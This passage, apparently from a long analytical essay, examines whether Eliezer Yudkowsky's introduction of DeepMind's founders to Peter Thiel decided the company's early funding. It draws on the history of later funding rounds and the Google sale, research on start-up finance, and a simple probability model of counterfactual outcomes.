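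Chau had also known Hassabis for some months and had already asked for more shares than DeepMind would give her, so the founders did not have to find a stranger to invest in a hurry. Nothing suggests that they had a similarly eager investor to turn to in 2010, when even David Gammon was offering much less than Founders Fund.

Chau's decision shows that DeepMind no longer depended on the AI-risk network to find a lead investor. Founders Fund, which DeepMind had reached through the institute, nearly caused the round to fail, and an investor with no known tie to the institute saved it. Her decision doesn't show that Founders Fund was unnecessary at the start, because its early money had paid for much of what attracted her.

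DeepMind struggled to raise money in 2013 even with results and famous backers, but the founders were asking for far more than in 2010, at a much higher valuation. Many investors who would risk £100,000 on an unproven idea could not put in $10m, and some who could would have refused at that valuation. If DeepMind had asked for only $5m in 2013, it might have had no trouble. The near-failure therefore doesn't show that raising money in 2010 was even harder.

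### Fundraising and the sale to Google

While DeepMind struggled to complete the round, Hassabis had an unanswered email from Alan Eustace, a senior Google executive. Eustace wrote that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, had named Hassabis to him that morning as someone doing revolutionary work in AI. After the funding scare, Hassabis reconsidered the offer. He told Mallaby that he had been having "inane conversations nonstop with investors" and felt that his brain was wasting away.

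Page argued that Hassabis could spend his career building a company like Google, or join Google and use what it had already built to work on AGI. Hassabis thought this was "a pretty good argument". He also expected Google to give him as many computers as he needed. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

DeepMind's later costs suggest he was right to doubt whether venture capital could pay for his plans. According to Pulse, the company's payroll and related costs were £44.3m in 2015, more than it had raised from investors in total before the sale. Mallaby writes that staff costs later reached $260m a year. Private investors have since put much larger sums into OpenAI and Anthropic, but in 2013 no AGI company had raised money on that scale.

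In Mallaby's account, Suleyman boasted that DeepMind had three billionaires behind it, Thiel, Chau and Musk, and later admitted that this was a bluff. All three had bought shares, but none had promised to pay for another ten years of research, and Thiel's fund had just declined to lead a funding round.

Musk may have unintentionally helped bring about the sale to Google. According to Mallaby, Musk bragged to Page about his stake in DeepMind, which would explain why Page sent Hassabis's name to Eustace. If so, the chain of contacts that began with Yudkowsky's introduction at Thiel's party continued through Nosek and Musk to the head of Google. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014 and turned against Hassabis after losing to Google.

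Google would probably have noticed DeepMind anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who joined Google in 2013, held 13,126 DeepMind shares by Pulse's count, so Page had at least one other source of information about the company. Facebook also found DeepMind and, according to Mallaby, offered more money than Google did. Hassabis turned Facebook down because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

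## What studies of start-up finance show about introductions

DeepMind's first round is a single case, so it can't show what would have happened without the introduction to Thiel. Economists have studied thousands of other start-ups and know something about how companies get found by investors and what happens to founders whom investors turn away.

### How investors find companies

Few venture capital deals begin with an email from a stranger. For *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms in the winter of 2015–16, asking where the deals each firm had closed in the past year came from.

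| Source of the deal | All firms | Firms that invest only in young companies |
|---|---|---|
| Professional network | 31% | 31% |
| Referral from another investor | 20% | 22% |
| Referral from a company the firm already owned shares in | 8% | 9% |
| The firm's own search | 28% | 23% |
| Direct approach by the founders | 10% | 12% |
| Computer analysis of data on companies | 2% | 1% |

Firms that invested only in young companies found 62% of their deals through people they knew. Thiel found DeepMind this way too, meeting its founders through the head of a charity he funded. The company would have been hard to find by searching, because in August 2010 it had no registered name or website.

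The 12% in the table is a share of completed deals, so it doesn't give the odds for a founder who writes to a fund without an introduction. Suppose a fund receives 1,000 proposals and makes ten investments, one of them in a company that had no introduction. If 900 of the proposals came without introductions, those founders had a 1 in 900 chance and introduced founders had a 9 in 100 chance. If only 100 came without introductions, everyone had a 1 in 100 chance. Well-connected founders may also have better companies, which would make introductions seem to help more than they do.

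The survey is more informative about the value of a meeting. For each investment, the early-stage firms considered 119 companies and met the managers of 34. Getting a meeting raised a company's odds from 1 in 119 to 1 in 34, about three and a half times. Part of that improvement reflects merit, because investors choose whom to meet. A typical founder who got a meeting still had a 97% chance of leaving without an investment. If Hassabis's odds were similar when he walked into Thiel's kitchen, he still had most of the persuading to do.

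The same firms made 1.5 written offers for every deal they completed, so about a third of their offers did not lead to a deal, in some cases because another fund had also made an offer. Many start-ups that attract one investor could evidently have found another. The low price that DeepMind's founders accepted suggests they could not. Their deal took more than six months, compared with an average of 73 days for early-stage deals, although the founders had to set up a company in that time.

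DeepMind was unusual by these investors' standards. Of the early-stage firms, 84% counted the business model as an important factor and 81% counted the product, and DeepMind had neither. But 53% ranked the founding team as the most important factor, and 17% used no financial measure to judge a deal. A company with remarkable founders and no revenue forecast was therefore a weak but plausible candidate at most firms. The survey came five years after DeepMind's first round and drew heavily on graduates of leading American business schools, so it is weaker evidence about the investors Hassabis could have reached from London.

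### What a personal tie adds

Scott Shane and Daniel Cable examined the effect of acquaintance more directly in *Network Ties, Reputation, and the Financing of New Ventures* (2002). They did fieldwork with 50 high-technology ventures and studied the decisions of 202 seed-stage investors, who supply a company's first outside money. They found that ties between founders and investors, direct or through a third person, influenced which ventures got funded. They concluded that the ties had this effect by passing on information, and thought explanations based on social obligation were overstated.

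If ties help by giving investors information, they should matter less once an investor knows a founder's reputation. Thiel could form his own opinion once Hassabis had pitched to him in person, so the introduction probably had most of its effect in the first few minutes of their acquaintance. The tie was unusual because most seed investors, unlike Thiel, would have learned nothing from a recommendation by Yudkowsky.

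Founders who lack connections to investors can also form them. Hallen and Eisenhardt (2012), in *Catalyzing Strategies and Efficient Tie Formation*, followed nine internet security companies that were looking for investors and found two equally efficient routes. Privileged companies relied on strong ties they already had, while the others used deliberate strategies to win over investors they did not know. Hassabis's long preparation for meeting Thiel looks much more like the second route, which is some reason to think he could have won Thiel over without Yudkowsky's help. But nine companies in one industry are a small basis for a general rule, and security software is easier to explain to a stranger than what DeepMind was proposing.

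### What makes an investor look twice

An introduction gets a founder a hearing, and what the introducer says may affect the outcome. In *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014) tested which facts about a start-up attract investors' interest. They worked with AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with angel investors and regularly emails them about promising companies. In the summer of 2013, they sent 16,981 emails about 21 real start-ups to 4,494 investors.

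Each email described the company's idea and gave up to three other details: the founders' backgrounds, the names of existing investors, and the company's traction, meaning early signs of success such as revenue or user growth. The researchers left out some of these details at random, so investors saw different descriptions of the same company. They then recorded which investors clicked to read more.

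Investors clicked in 16.5% of the emails they opened. Information about the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about an eighth. Information about traction and existing investors had no clear effect on average, but people who had never invested before, about 18% of the sample, responded to all three. The published version, *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017), adds evidence that choosing companies by their founders is a rational strategy.

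These results suggest that DeepMind was well placed to interest investors, since its founders were its only asset. AngelList mentioned a team only if it could cite a degree from a top university or a job at a top company, and Hassabis and Legg would have qualified easily. An experienced investor who read a summary of their careers might well have wanted to know more, whoever sent it. The finding that investors didn't respond to information about a company's existing investors also counts a little against the idea that David Gammon, an experienced angel, merely followed Thiel.

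But the experiment measured clicks, so it tested only the first stage of investors' screening. Bernstein told Zimmerman (2015), in the Stanford business school article *Shai Bernstein*, that an early-stage investor might see 1,000 business plans a year, hold 50 meetings and invest in two companies. AngelList had also chosen all 21 companies in the experiment, so each arrived with a kind of introduction, and the experiment can't show how they would have done without one. Most were in information technology or consumer products, and the median company already had three employees besides its founders.

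The experiment also shows how easily a study without randomization can exaggerate effects. When the researchers analysed only the emails that AngelList would normally have sent, the apparent effect of the founders' backgrounds doubled to 4.6 points, and that of traction rose from 1.6 to 3.7. Start-ups with impressive founders tend to have other attractions, and a simple comparison doesn't separate the effects of those attractions from the effect of the founders. A comparison of start-ups with and without introductions could easily exaggerate the effect of an introduction in the same way.

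### Whether early money changes a company's fate

The introduction mattered only if the money it led to made a difference. Companies that raise money do better than companies that don't, but investors pick the better companies, so the comparison is weak evidence that the money helped. Kerr, Lerner and Schoar (2011) avoided this problem in *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* by using records from two American angel groups, Tech Coast Angels in California and CommonAngels in Boston.

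They found the level of interest among an angel group's members at which the group became much more likely to invest, and compared start-ups just above that level with start-ups just below it. The two sets were about equally promising when they applied, so a later difference between them probably came from the angels' support.

The funding rate at Tech Coast Angels jumped at about twenty interested members. The group funded 17% of the companies that interested 15 to 19 members and 38% of those that interested 20 to 24. The researchers used a similar threshold for CommonAngels, which gave them 130 companies that had applied to the two groups between 2001 and 2006. Companies above the threshold were 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to still be in business in December 2010, or to have had a successful sale or stock market listing by then.

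The direction of that result is more believable than its size. Being above the threshold raised a company's chance of funding by only about 32 percentage points. If funding explained the whole difference in survival, it would have saved about 70 of every 100 companies that were funded because they were above the threshold. That is hard to believe, since only 45 of the 130 companies had failed. Kerr and colleagues used the threshold only to confirm the direction of their findings.

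Early money had no clear effect on later fundraising. In a simple comparison, companies that the angels had funded were 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to raise money again. Near the funding threshold, the difference was 7 points in one calculation and minus 3 in another, and neither was distinguishable from zero. In the final version of *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (2014), Kerr, Lerner and Schoar suggest that the advice and business contacts these groups provide may matter more than their money.

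This sample is weak evidence that DeepMind could have skipped its first round and still attracted the investors of 2011 and 2012. Of the 87 companies from Tech Coast Angels, only two were at the idea stage, and more than half already had revenue. A company with customers can survive a refusal and apply elsewhere a year later with better sales figures. DeepMind had no sales, so its first money probably did more for its survival and later fundraising than funding did for the average company in this study.

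A famous investor's name alone may also help a start-up. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues ran another experiment on AngelList, this time with people looking for jobs at start-ups. When the site told randomly chosen job seekers that a top-tier investor had backed a company, they showed significantly more interest in it. The effect was stronger for younger companies, while news that a company had recently raised money made no difference. DeepMind might have found hiring harder if it had raised the same £2m from unknown British angels. But the specialists it wanted were mostly European academics, who may have cared less about a Californian investor's name than about the chance to work on AGI.

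### What happens after a refusal

About 30% of the companies the angel groups rejected found another investor. This is a rough estimate from the groups' records. Every company the angels funded had, by definition, received venture finance, and the rejected companies were 70 percentage points less likely to have received any. The figure is probably too low for strong companies, because the researchers left out those that withdrew their applications to Tech Coast Angels, mostly after a venture capital firm had funded them.

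More recent work gives a similar figure for a much larger group. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of a Chicago fund that considered more than 8,000 very young companies between 2015 and 2021, and tracks how much venture capital each company had raised by March 2024. About 30% had raised at least $1m, and about 10% at least $10m.

The fund analysed 366 of the companies closely and invested in 114. Of those it analysed and turned down, 60% still raised at least $1m, and 15% raised at least $10m. So a company that interested one careful investor was more likely than not to raise a modest sum without that investor. Thiel's interest would put DeepMind in this more promising group, but the many refusals Hassabis remembered would suggest its chances were lower.

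The fund also scored each company it analysed. A high score for the founding team was associated with raising at least $1m but did not predict raising more than $10m. Product and market scores better predicted the larger sums. DeepMind's history partly fits that pattern. Its founders were enough to attract a small first round, and its lack of a product became a problem in the much more ambitious third round. The second round fits less well, since DeepMind raised £15m while it still had nothing to sell.

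The 60% figure overstates DeepMind's chances in 2010. The Chicago fund looked at companies in software, consumer goods, digital health and financial technology, most of which could name a future customer. Some had more than eight years to raise their $1m, a period that included the investment boom of 2021, whereas DeepMind's founders needed money before they gave up or took other jobs. The fund also rarely led a round, and its typical first investment grew from $35,000 to $375,000 over the period. A company it turned down had usually lost a small contributor, whereas DeepMind would have lost its lead investor if Thiel had refused.

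## Would DeepMind have been funded without the introduction?

Of DeepMind's five best-known backers, the Singularity Institute introduced only Peter Thiel to the founders. He was probably the hardest to replace, because his fund supplied most of the first round, when the company had nothing to show. The sums below are the best available figures.

| Backer | Route | First investment | Sum | Link to the AI-risk network | Ease of replacement |
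|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel (Founders Fund) | Place at the Summit, then Yudkowsky's introduction | Winter 2010–11 | About $2.25m, and perhaps $9.2m in 2013 | Donor to the institute since 2005 | Hard |
| David Gammon | Unknown, perhaps through games or Cambridge | February 2011 | Under £600,000 | None known | Money easy, advice harder |
| Jaan Tallinn | Approached Hassabis at a conference | Winter 2011–12 | Perhaps £1m to £2m over two rounds | Donor to the institute since 2009 | Easy |
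| Elon Musk | Introduction by Luke Nosek of Founders Fund | 2012 or 2013 | $5m, according to Isaacson | None of his own at the time | Fairly easy |
| Solina Chau (Horizons Ventures) | Unknown, probably a business contact | 2013 | $13.6m, according to Mallaby | None known | Hard at short notice |

All five met Hassabis in person, and none was buying a product. Four were investing their own money, their family's or, in Chau's case, that of a single billionaire. Founders Fund also invested for clients, but Thiel had helped set it up and could commit it to an odd idea he liked. So DeepMind's known backers were nearly all people who could invest without defending a business plan to a committee. A replacement for Thiel would probably have been another such person, and such people are harder to find than venture capital firms, which invite proposals.

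The backers differed in how much they depended on one another. Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's fund, so without Thiel, DeepMind probably wouldn't have received Musk's money either. Gammon apparently found the company without Thiel's help, though Thiel's interest may have reassured him. Chau may have had her own route to the company, but she invested in a laboratory that earlier rounds had funded.

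The network's share of the money fell quickly. Thiel's Founders Fund supplied about 70% of the first round. DeepMind raised about $52m in total before the sale. Founders Fund and Tallinn's fund together supplied roughly a quarter of that if Founders Fund did invest $9.2m in 2013, and about a tenth if it didn't.

### Claims of credit and regret

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known claim on Yudkowsky's behalf in a post of 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". One reason he gave was that Yudkowsky "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", the range of ideas that people could respectably discuss.

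No account of DeepMind's early funding mentions Altman, so he was probably repeating what he had heard. He may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, who had hoped to prevent a race to build AGI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Digitalwala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), apparently a repost of a news article, compares the post to rubbing salt in a wound. Still, Altman claimed only that Yudkowsky "helped" DeepMind get funded, which is true if he made funding somewhat more likely, even if the founders would probably have found the money without him.

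The *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, in DT Next's reprint, goes further and says that Google "owes some of its AI success" to him. That is true only if DeepMind needed Thiel and Google needed DeepMind, but Google had hired Geoffrey Hinton before it bought the company. Alton's *Spectator* article, *The end is nigh*, says only that Yudkowsky "played a role" in introducing the founders to their first funder, which the accounts of the party support.

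The most hostile version comes from Landau-Taylor (2025), who argues in the *Palladium* magazine essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who feared AI have repeatedly sped up its development. He writes that DeepMind "relied on the Rationalists for its early funding". The Rationalists are a movement that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well, and its members overlap heavily with the AI-risk network. His evidence is that Thiel, a donor to the institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events, and that Tallinn was "a critical early investor".

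He is wrong about Tallinn, who missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Other critics have made the same mistake. One online forum post listing the movement's contributions to AI companies calls Tallinn's and Musk's money "seed investments", though neither man invested until DeepMind had been running for about a year.

Landau-Taylor's claim therefore depends on whether Thiel counts as a Rationalist. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, but in 2009 he said his greatest fear was that the singularity would come too slowly. According to the New Statesman (2025), he has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". The movement supplied most of DeepMind's first round if a donation is enough to make him a Rationalist, but no known part of it if he had to share the movement's main worry.

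Landau-Taylor also says the movement's leaders could have foreseen the harm. In 2013 he asked two of them, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether their publicity about AGI might inspire people to build it. By his account, both agreed this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. That conversation was about publicity and came three years after the Summit, so it doesn't show what Yudkowsky was thinking at Thiel's party. But the organisers of the 2010 conference knew that Hassabis wanted to build AGI, because he announced it in the title of his talk.

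In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, write that they introduced Hassabis and Legg to "their first major funder" at a conference they had organised. They list the introduction among effects of the institute's work that they "now regard with ambivalence or regret". This is good evidence that the introduction happened, since people seldom invent an act they regret. They also treat the invitation and the meeting as one event, although according to the fullest account the meeting took place at Thiel's home.

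The two authors don't say that DeepMind would have failed without them. They could reasonably regret the risk they took in making the introduction without believing that. Their ambivalence is also understandable. One of Yudkowsky's defenders has argued on a forum that he improved matters, because DeepMind's leaders cared more about safety than the banks or large technology companies that would otherwise have led the field. On that view, the introduction mattered because it influenced who built advanced AI, even if somebody would have built it anyway.

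Gammon's money, Hassabis's year of preparation and Tallinn's small, late stake all count against the larger claims, but none of them identifies another investor who would have led a £2m round in 2010.

### Reaching Thiel by another route

If Yudkowsky had stayed at home that evening, Hassabis would still have been at Thiel's party with his chess remark ready, and according to the *New York Times*, it was the chess that interested Thiel. Without the invitation to the party, Hassabis would have needed help from Legg's acquaintances, a letter to Founders Fund or a second try at the 2011 Summit.

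In Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Mallaby credits Luke Nosek with championing DeepMind inside Founders Fund when most people considered AI a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to back companies on instinct. If Nosek was the investment's main supporter, DeepMind's founders might have secured the fund's money through him, without attending a party at Thiel's home.

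Nosek's support may also explain why the deal didn't fall through during the four months between the pitch and the agreement, when Thiel had doubts about London. If so, Yudkowsky's recommendation mattered mainly at the start, and Nosek did more to get the money paid. But nothing suggests that Hassabis knew Nosek before August 2010. A partner can also champion a company because the head of the firm already likes it, in which case Nosek's enthusiasm came from the meeting with Thiel. The summary is also imprecise and misspells Nosek's name.

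### Another investor in Thiel's place

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published as a transcript, Hassabis recalled his early pitches to British venture capitalists, in which he proposed to first solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". He said there weren't many such investors in Britain and that they were "quite confused".

McDowell's introduction says that Hassabis pitched to "a few" venture capitalists in 2010, while Tremendous says he pitched to "countless investors". Neither gives a number, but McDowell's version is closer to what Hassabis said at Stanford, that there weren't many firms to pitch to. Millicosm writes that he and Legg then went to America to find their first money, but Thiel is the only American investor these accounts name from that year. They may well have approached few other American investors before Thiel agreed.

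DeepMind's later backers are the obvious candidates to replace Thiel. Tallinn could probably have afforded £1.4m, but he preferred small stakes. Musk and Chau didn't meet Hassabis until 2012, and Musk met him only through Founders Fund. Neuron Makers, an unsigned online history, calls DeepMind "close to unfundable" but lists Horizons and Founders Fund among its funders. Horizons invested more than two years after Thiel, so its investment is poor evidence of whether DeepMind could have found other funding in 2010.

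The AI-risk network had no other obvious lead investor. Shortly before he helped found DeepMind, Legg suggested in an online comment that a parent organisation should act as "a kind of AGI VC company", backing several promising teams and dropping those that failed. Such an organisation could have funded DeepMind in Thiel's place, but evidently none was ready to do so.

Ten angel investors might have matched Founders Fund by investing £140,000 each. Somebody would have had to set the price and collect commitments, and Gammon, a former banker, could perhaps have done it. But he would have had to find nine more people like himself to invest in a company whose plan had confused professional investors.

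### A smaller or later start

If Thiel had refused and the other first-round investors had still invested, DeepMind would have had about £600,000. That would have paid three researchers £100,000 a year each for two years, with the three founders working unpaid. Hassabis said at Stanford that the founders took no salary in the early days.

He also gave an idea of how such a company might have failed. For what felt like six months, though he said it might have been two, DeepMind's first Atari program kept losing 21–0 at *Pong* to the simple opponent built into the game. Money was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether the founders had started ten or even twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long was winning whole games.

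Three researchers would have cost £150,000 over six months without scoring a point at Pong. A company with £600,000 could have survived that, but one with £200,000 would have spent three-quarters of its money with nothing to show a new investor. The lower figure is plausible. Hassabis recalled DeepMind's entire funding as "the couple of million dollars of funding that we had". If he meant that literally, Founders Fund's $2.25m was nearly all of it, and the other investors put in much less than £600,000.

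However, he may have conflated two periods. According to Millicosm's summary of Mallaby, DeepMind chose the Atari games around the time of the 2012 image recognition contest. By then the company had raised £15m in its second round and easily had enough money to get through six bad months. In that case, DeepMind was short of money in 2011 but struggled with *Pong* in 2012, so the story is weaker evidence that a smaller company would have collapsed.

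A later start would have caused different problems. A company founded in the autumn of 2011 would have had about one year to recruit before the 2012 contest, instead of the two or so that DeepMind had. It could still have hired good people, but it would have had fewer results by the time Google and Facebook began looking for AI researchers. Those firms might then have hired the founders individually, before the company had much worth buying.

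On the other hand, a founder raising money in 2013 could have pointed to the success of neural networks, whereas in 2010, as Hassabis recalled in Ahmed's article, "nothing was working". The delay might therefore have made DeepMind easier to fund, even if it also meant losing its lead.

### No company at all

Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was a teenager, when he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman. At Stanford he said he would have been doing this work "even if it hadn't worked out", in academia or elsewhere. His earlier career supports this, although he said it as a Nobel laureate, and successful people tend to remember their paths as inevitable. After his games company closed, he went back to university to study the brain.

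That makes it unlikely that he would have given up AI, but DeepMind also needed Legg and Suleyman to stay with the project, and enough money to employ full-time researchers on a single goal. Without a first round of funding, Hassabis and Legg could have stayed at UCL, but they would not have had a company with about fifty researchers for Google to buy three years later. Suleyman, who was not a scientist, would have had little reason to join a university research group.

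The founders registered the company in September 2010, before Founders Fund had signed anything, so they were prepared to begin without a firm agreement. But Thiel had already invited them to pitch and liked what he heard, so the registration doesn't show what they would have done without him.

Of the four alternatives, no DeepMind at all would require the most failures. Thiel, other lead investors and smaller backers would all have had to fail to provide money, and the founders would have had to stop trying. A smaller or later company would require only the loss of Thiel's money and some difficulty in replacing it.

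### Putting numbers on it

The argument can be put as a simple formula. Let *m* be the chance that the founders would have won Thiel's money by another route in time. Let *r* be the chance that other investors would have replaced his money if they had not. The introduction was decisive only if both alternatives would have failed:

Chance that the introduction was decisive = (1 − m) × (1 − r)

The inputs below are illustrations. Nobody has measured either of them.

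| Chance of another route to Thiel (*m*) | Chance of replacing his money (*r*) | Chance that the introduction was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

Reasonable people could choose any of these rows, so the formula can't settle the dispute, but it does show where they disagree. Someone who thinks the introduction was almost certainly decisive has to believe that both alternatives were very unlikely, while someone who thinks it hardly mattered only has to believe that one of them was very likely.

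The founders had to reach Thiel and then persuade him, so *m* is the product of two chances. If each was 0.7, *m* was 0.49. Legg's acquaintances, Nosek's position at the fund and the 2011 Summit make it more likely that they would have reached him. Hassabis's year of preparation makes it more likely that he would have kept trying, but it also lowers *m* somewhat, because he found no easier route in that year. Thiel's existing interest in AGI raises the chance of persuading him, but that chance was lower if he relied heavily on Yudkowsky's opinion of the founders.

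Gammon's willingness to invest raises *r*, as does the possibility that Hassabis had pitched to only a few firms. The low price the founders accepted, the confusion of British venture capitalists, and Mallaby's judgement that no other capital was available all lower it.

The handshake and the invitation need separate values of *m*. Suppose *r* is 0.3 in both cases. If Hassabis, once inside the house, had an 80% chance of winning Thiel over without the handshake, the handshake had a 14% chance of being decisive. If he had only a 50% chance of getting Thiel's money without the invitation, the invitation had a 35% chance of being decisive. Losing the invitation might also have lowered *r*, because the Summit brought the founders into contact with other rich people interested in AI. Tallinn may have been one of them, if he met Hassabis at a Summit.

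The result also depends on what counts as a replacement. Somebody willing to lead a £2m round was much harder to find than a few people willing to fund a small start. If *m* is 0.5 and the chance of replacing the full sum was 30%, the probability that the introduction decided the size of the first round is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. If the chance of raising enough to begin was 80%, the probability that it decided whether DeepMind existed is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10.

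### Where the formula fails

Multiplying the two chances works only if *r* is the chance of finding other money in the cases where DeepMind couldn't have raised money from Thiel. That chance may be lower than it looks, because the same things that made Thiel hard to win over would have put off other investors. Suppose 2010 was equally likely to be an easy or a hard year for raising money for AGI, and that *m* and *r* were 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy year, and 0.2 and 0.1 in a hard one.

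The averages are then 0.5 and 0.35, and the formula gives 0.325. But the chance that the introduction was decisive was 0.08 in an easy year and 0.72 in a hard one, which averages 0.40. Using the averages understates the introduction's importance because it ignores that both alternatives tended to fail together in hard years.

The link could also work the other way. Hassabis spent a lot of effort on one investor. If he had learned early that he could not reach Thiel, he might have used the time to approach twenty others, and *r* would have been higher in the cases where *m* failed. A refusal from Thiel after a full pitch would have been worse than never meeting him, since other investors might have heard about it and wondered what problem he had seen.

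Whether an alternative came "in time" depends on how long the founders could wait. Suppose they had a 40% chance of winning Thiel's money by another route within six months and a 70% chance within eighteen. With *r* at 0.3, the chance that the introduction was decisive is 42% if they could wait six months and 21% if they could wait eighteen. How long they could wait would have depended on their savings, their jobs at UCL and their patience, which none of the accounts describes in detail.

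The formula also counts the introduction as making a difference only if DeepMind would have gone unfunded without it. If the founders had raised the same £1.4m from Thiel a year later, the introduction would count for nothing, although DeepMind might have lost several of its best early recruits. It would also count for nothing if another investor had put up the full sum but insisted on a product. A fuller calculation would give each possible history a probability and compare how much DeepMind would have achieved in each, but there is far too little evidence to estimate those numbers.

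### The institute's influence before 2010

Thiel had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute since 2005 (Mind Matters, 2025). If those five years of support helped convince him that AGI was possible, the institute influenced DeepMind's funding before anyone introduced him to Hassabis. Asking only what would have happened without the introduction misses that influence, because Thiel would still have held the same views.

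To measure the effect of the institute as a whole, we have to imagine a history without it. The Summit would not have existed in the form it took, Legg would not have won a prize from the institute, and Tallinn might not have come to see AI as a danger. Thiel might also have been less ready to listen. If these changes lowered *m* from 0.5 to 0.2 and *r* stayed at 0.3, the chance that the institute as a whole was decisive would be 56%, compared with 35% for the introduction alone.

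These two kinds of credit partly compete. The more the institute had already done to interest Thiel in AGI, the easier it would have been for the founders to persuade him without the introduction.

The institute's influence on Thiel's views is uncertain. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", and he was at least describing his own experience. These accounts include no similar statement from Thiel. His worry about slow technological progress could have drawn him to both AGI and the institute. Ray Kurzweil was also promoting the singularity to a much larger audience, so Thiel could have learned of it without Yudkowsky.

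The institute had even less influence on the founders' ambitions, which predated their contact with it, although Legg may have taken some of his later concern about the dangers of AI from Yudkowsky's circle.
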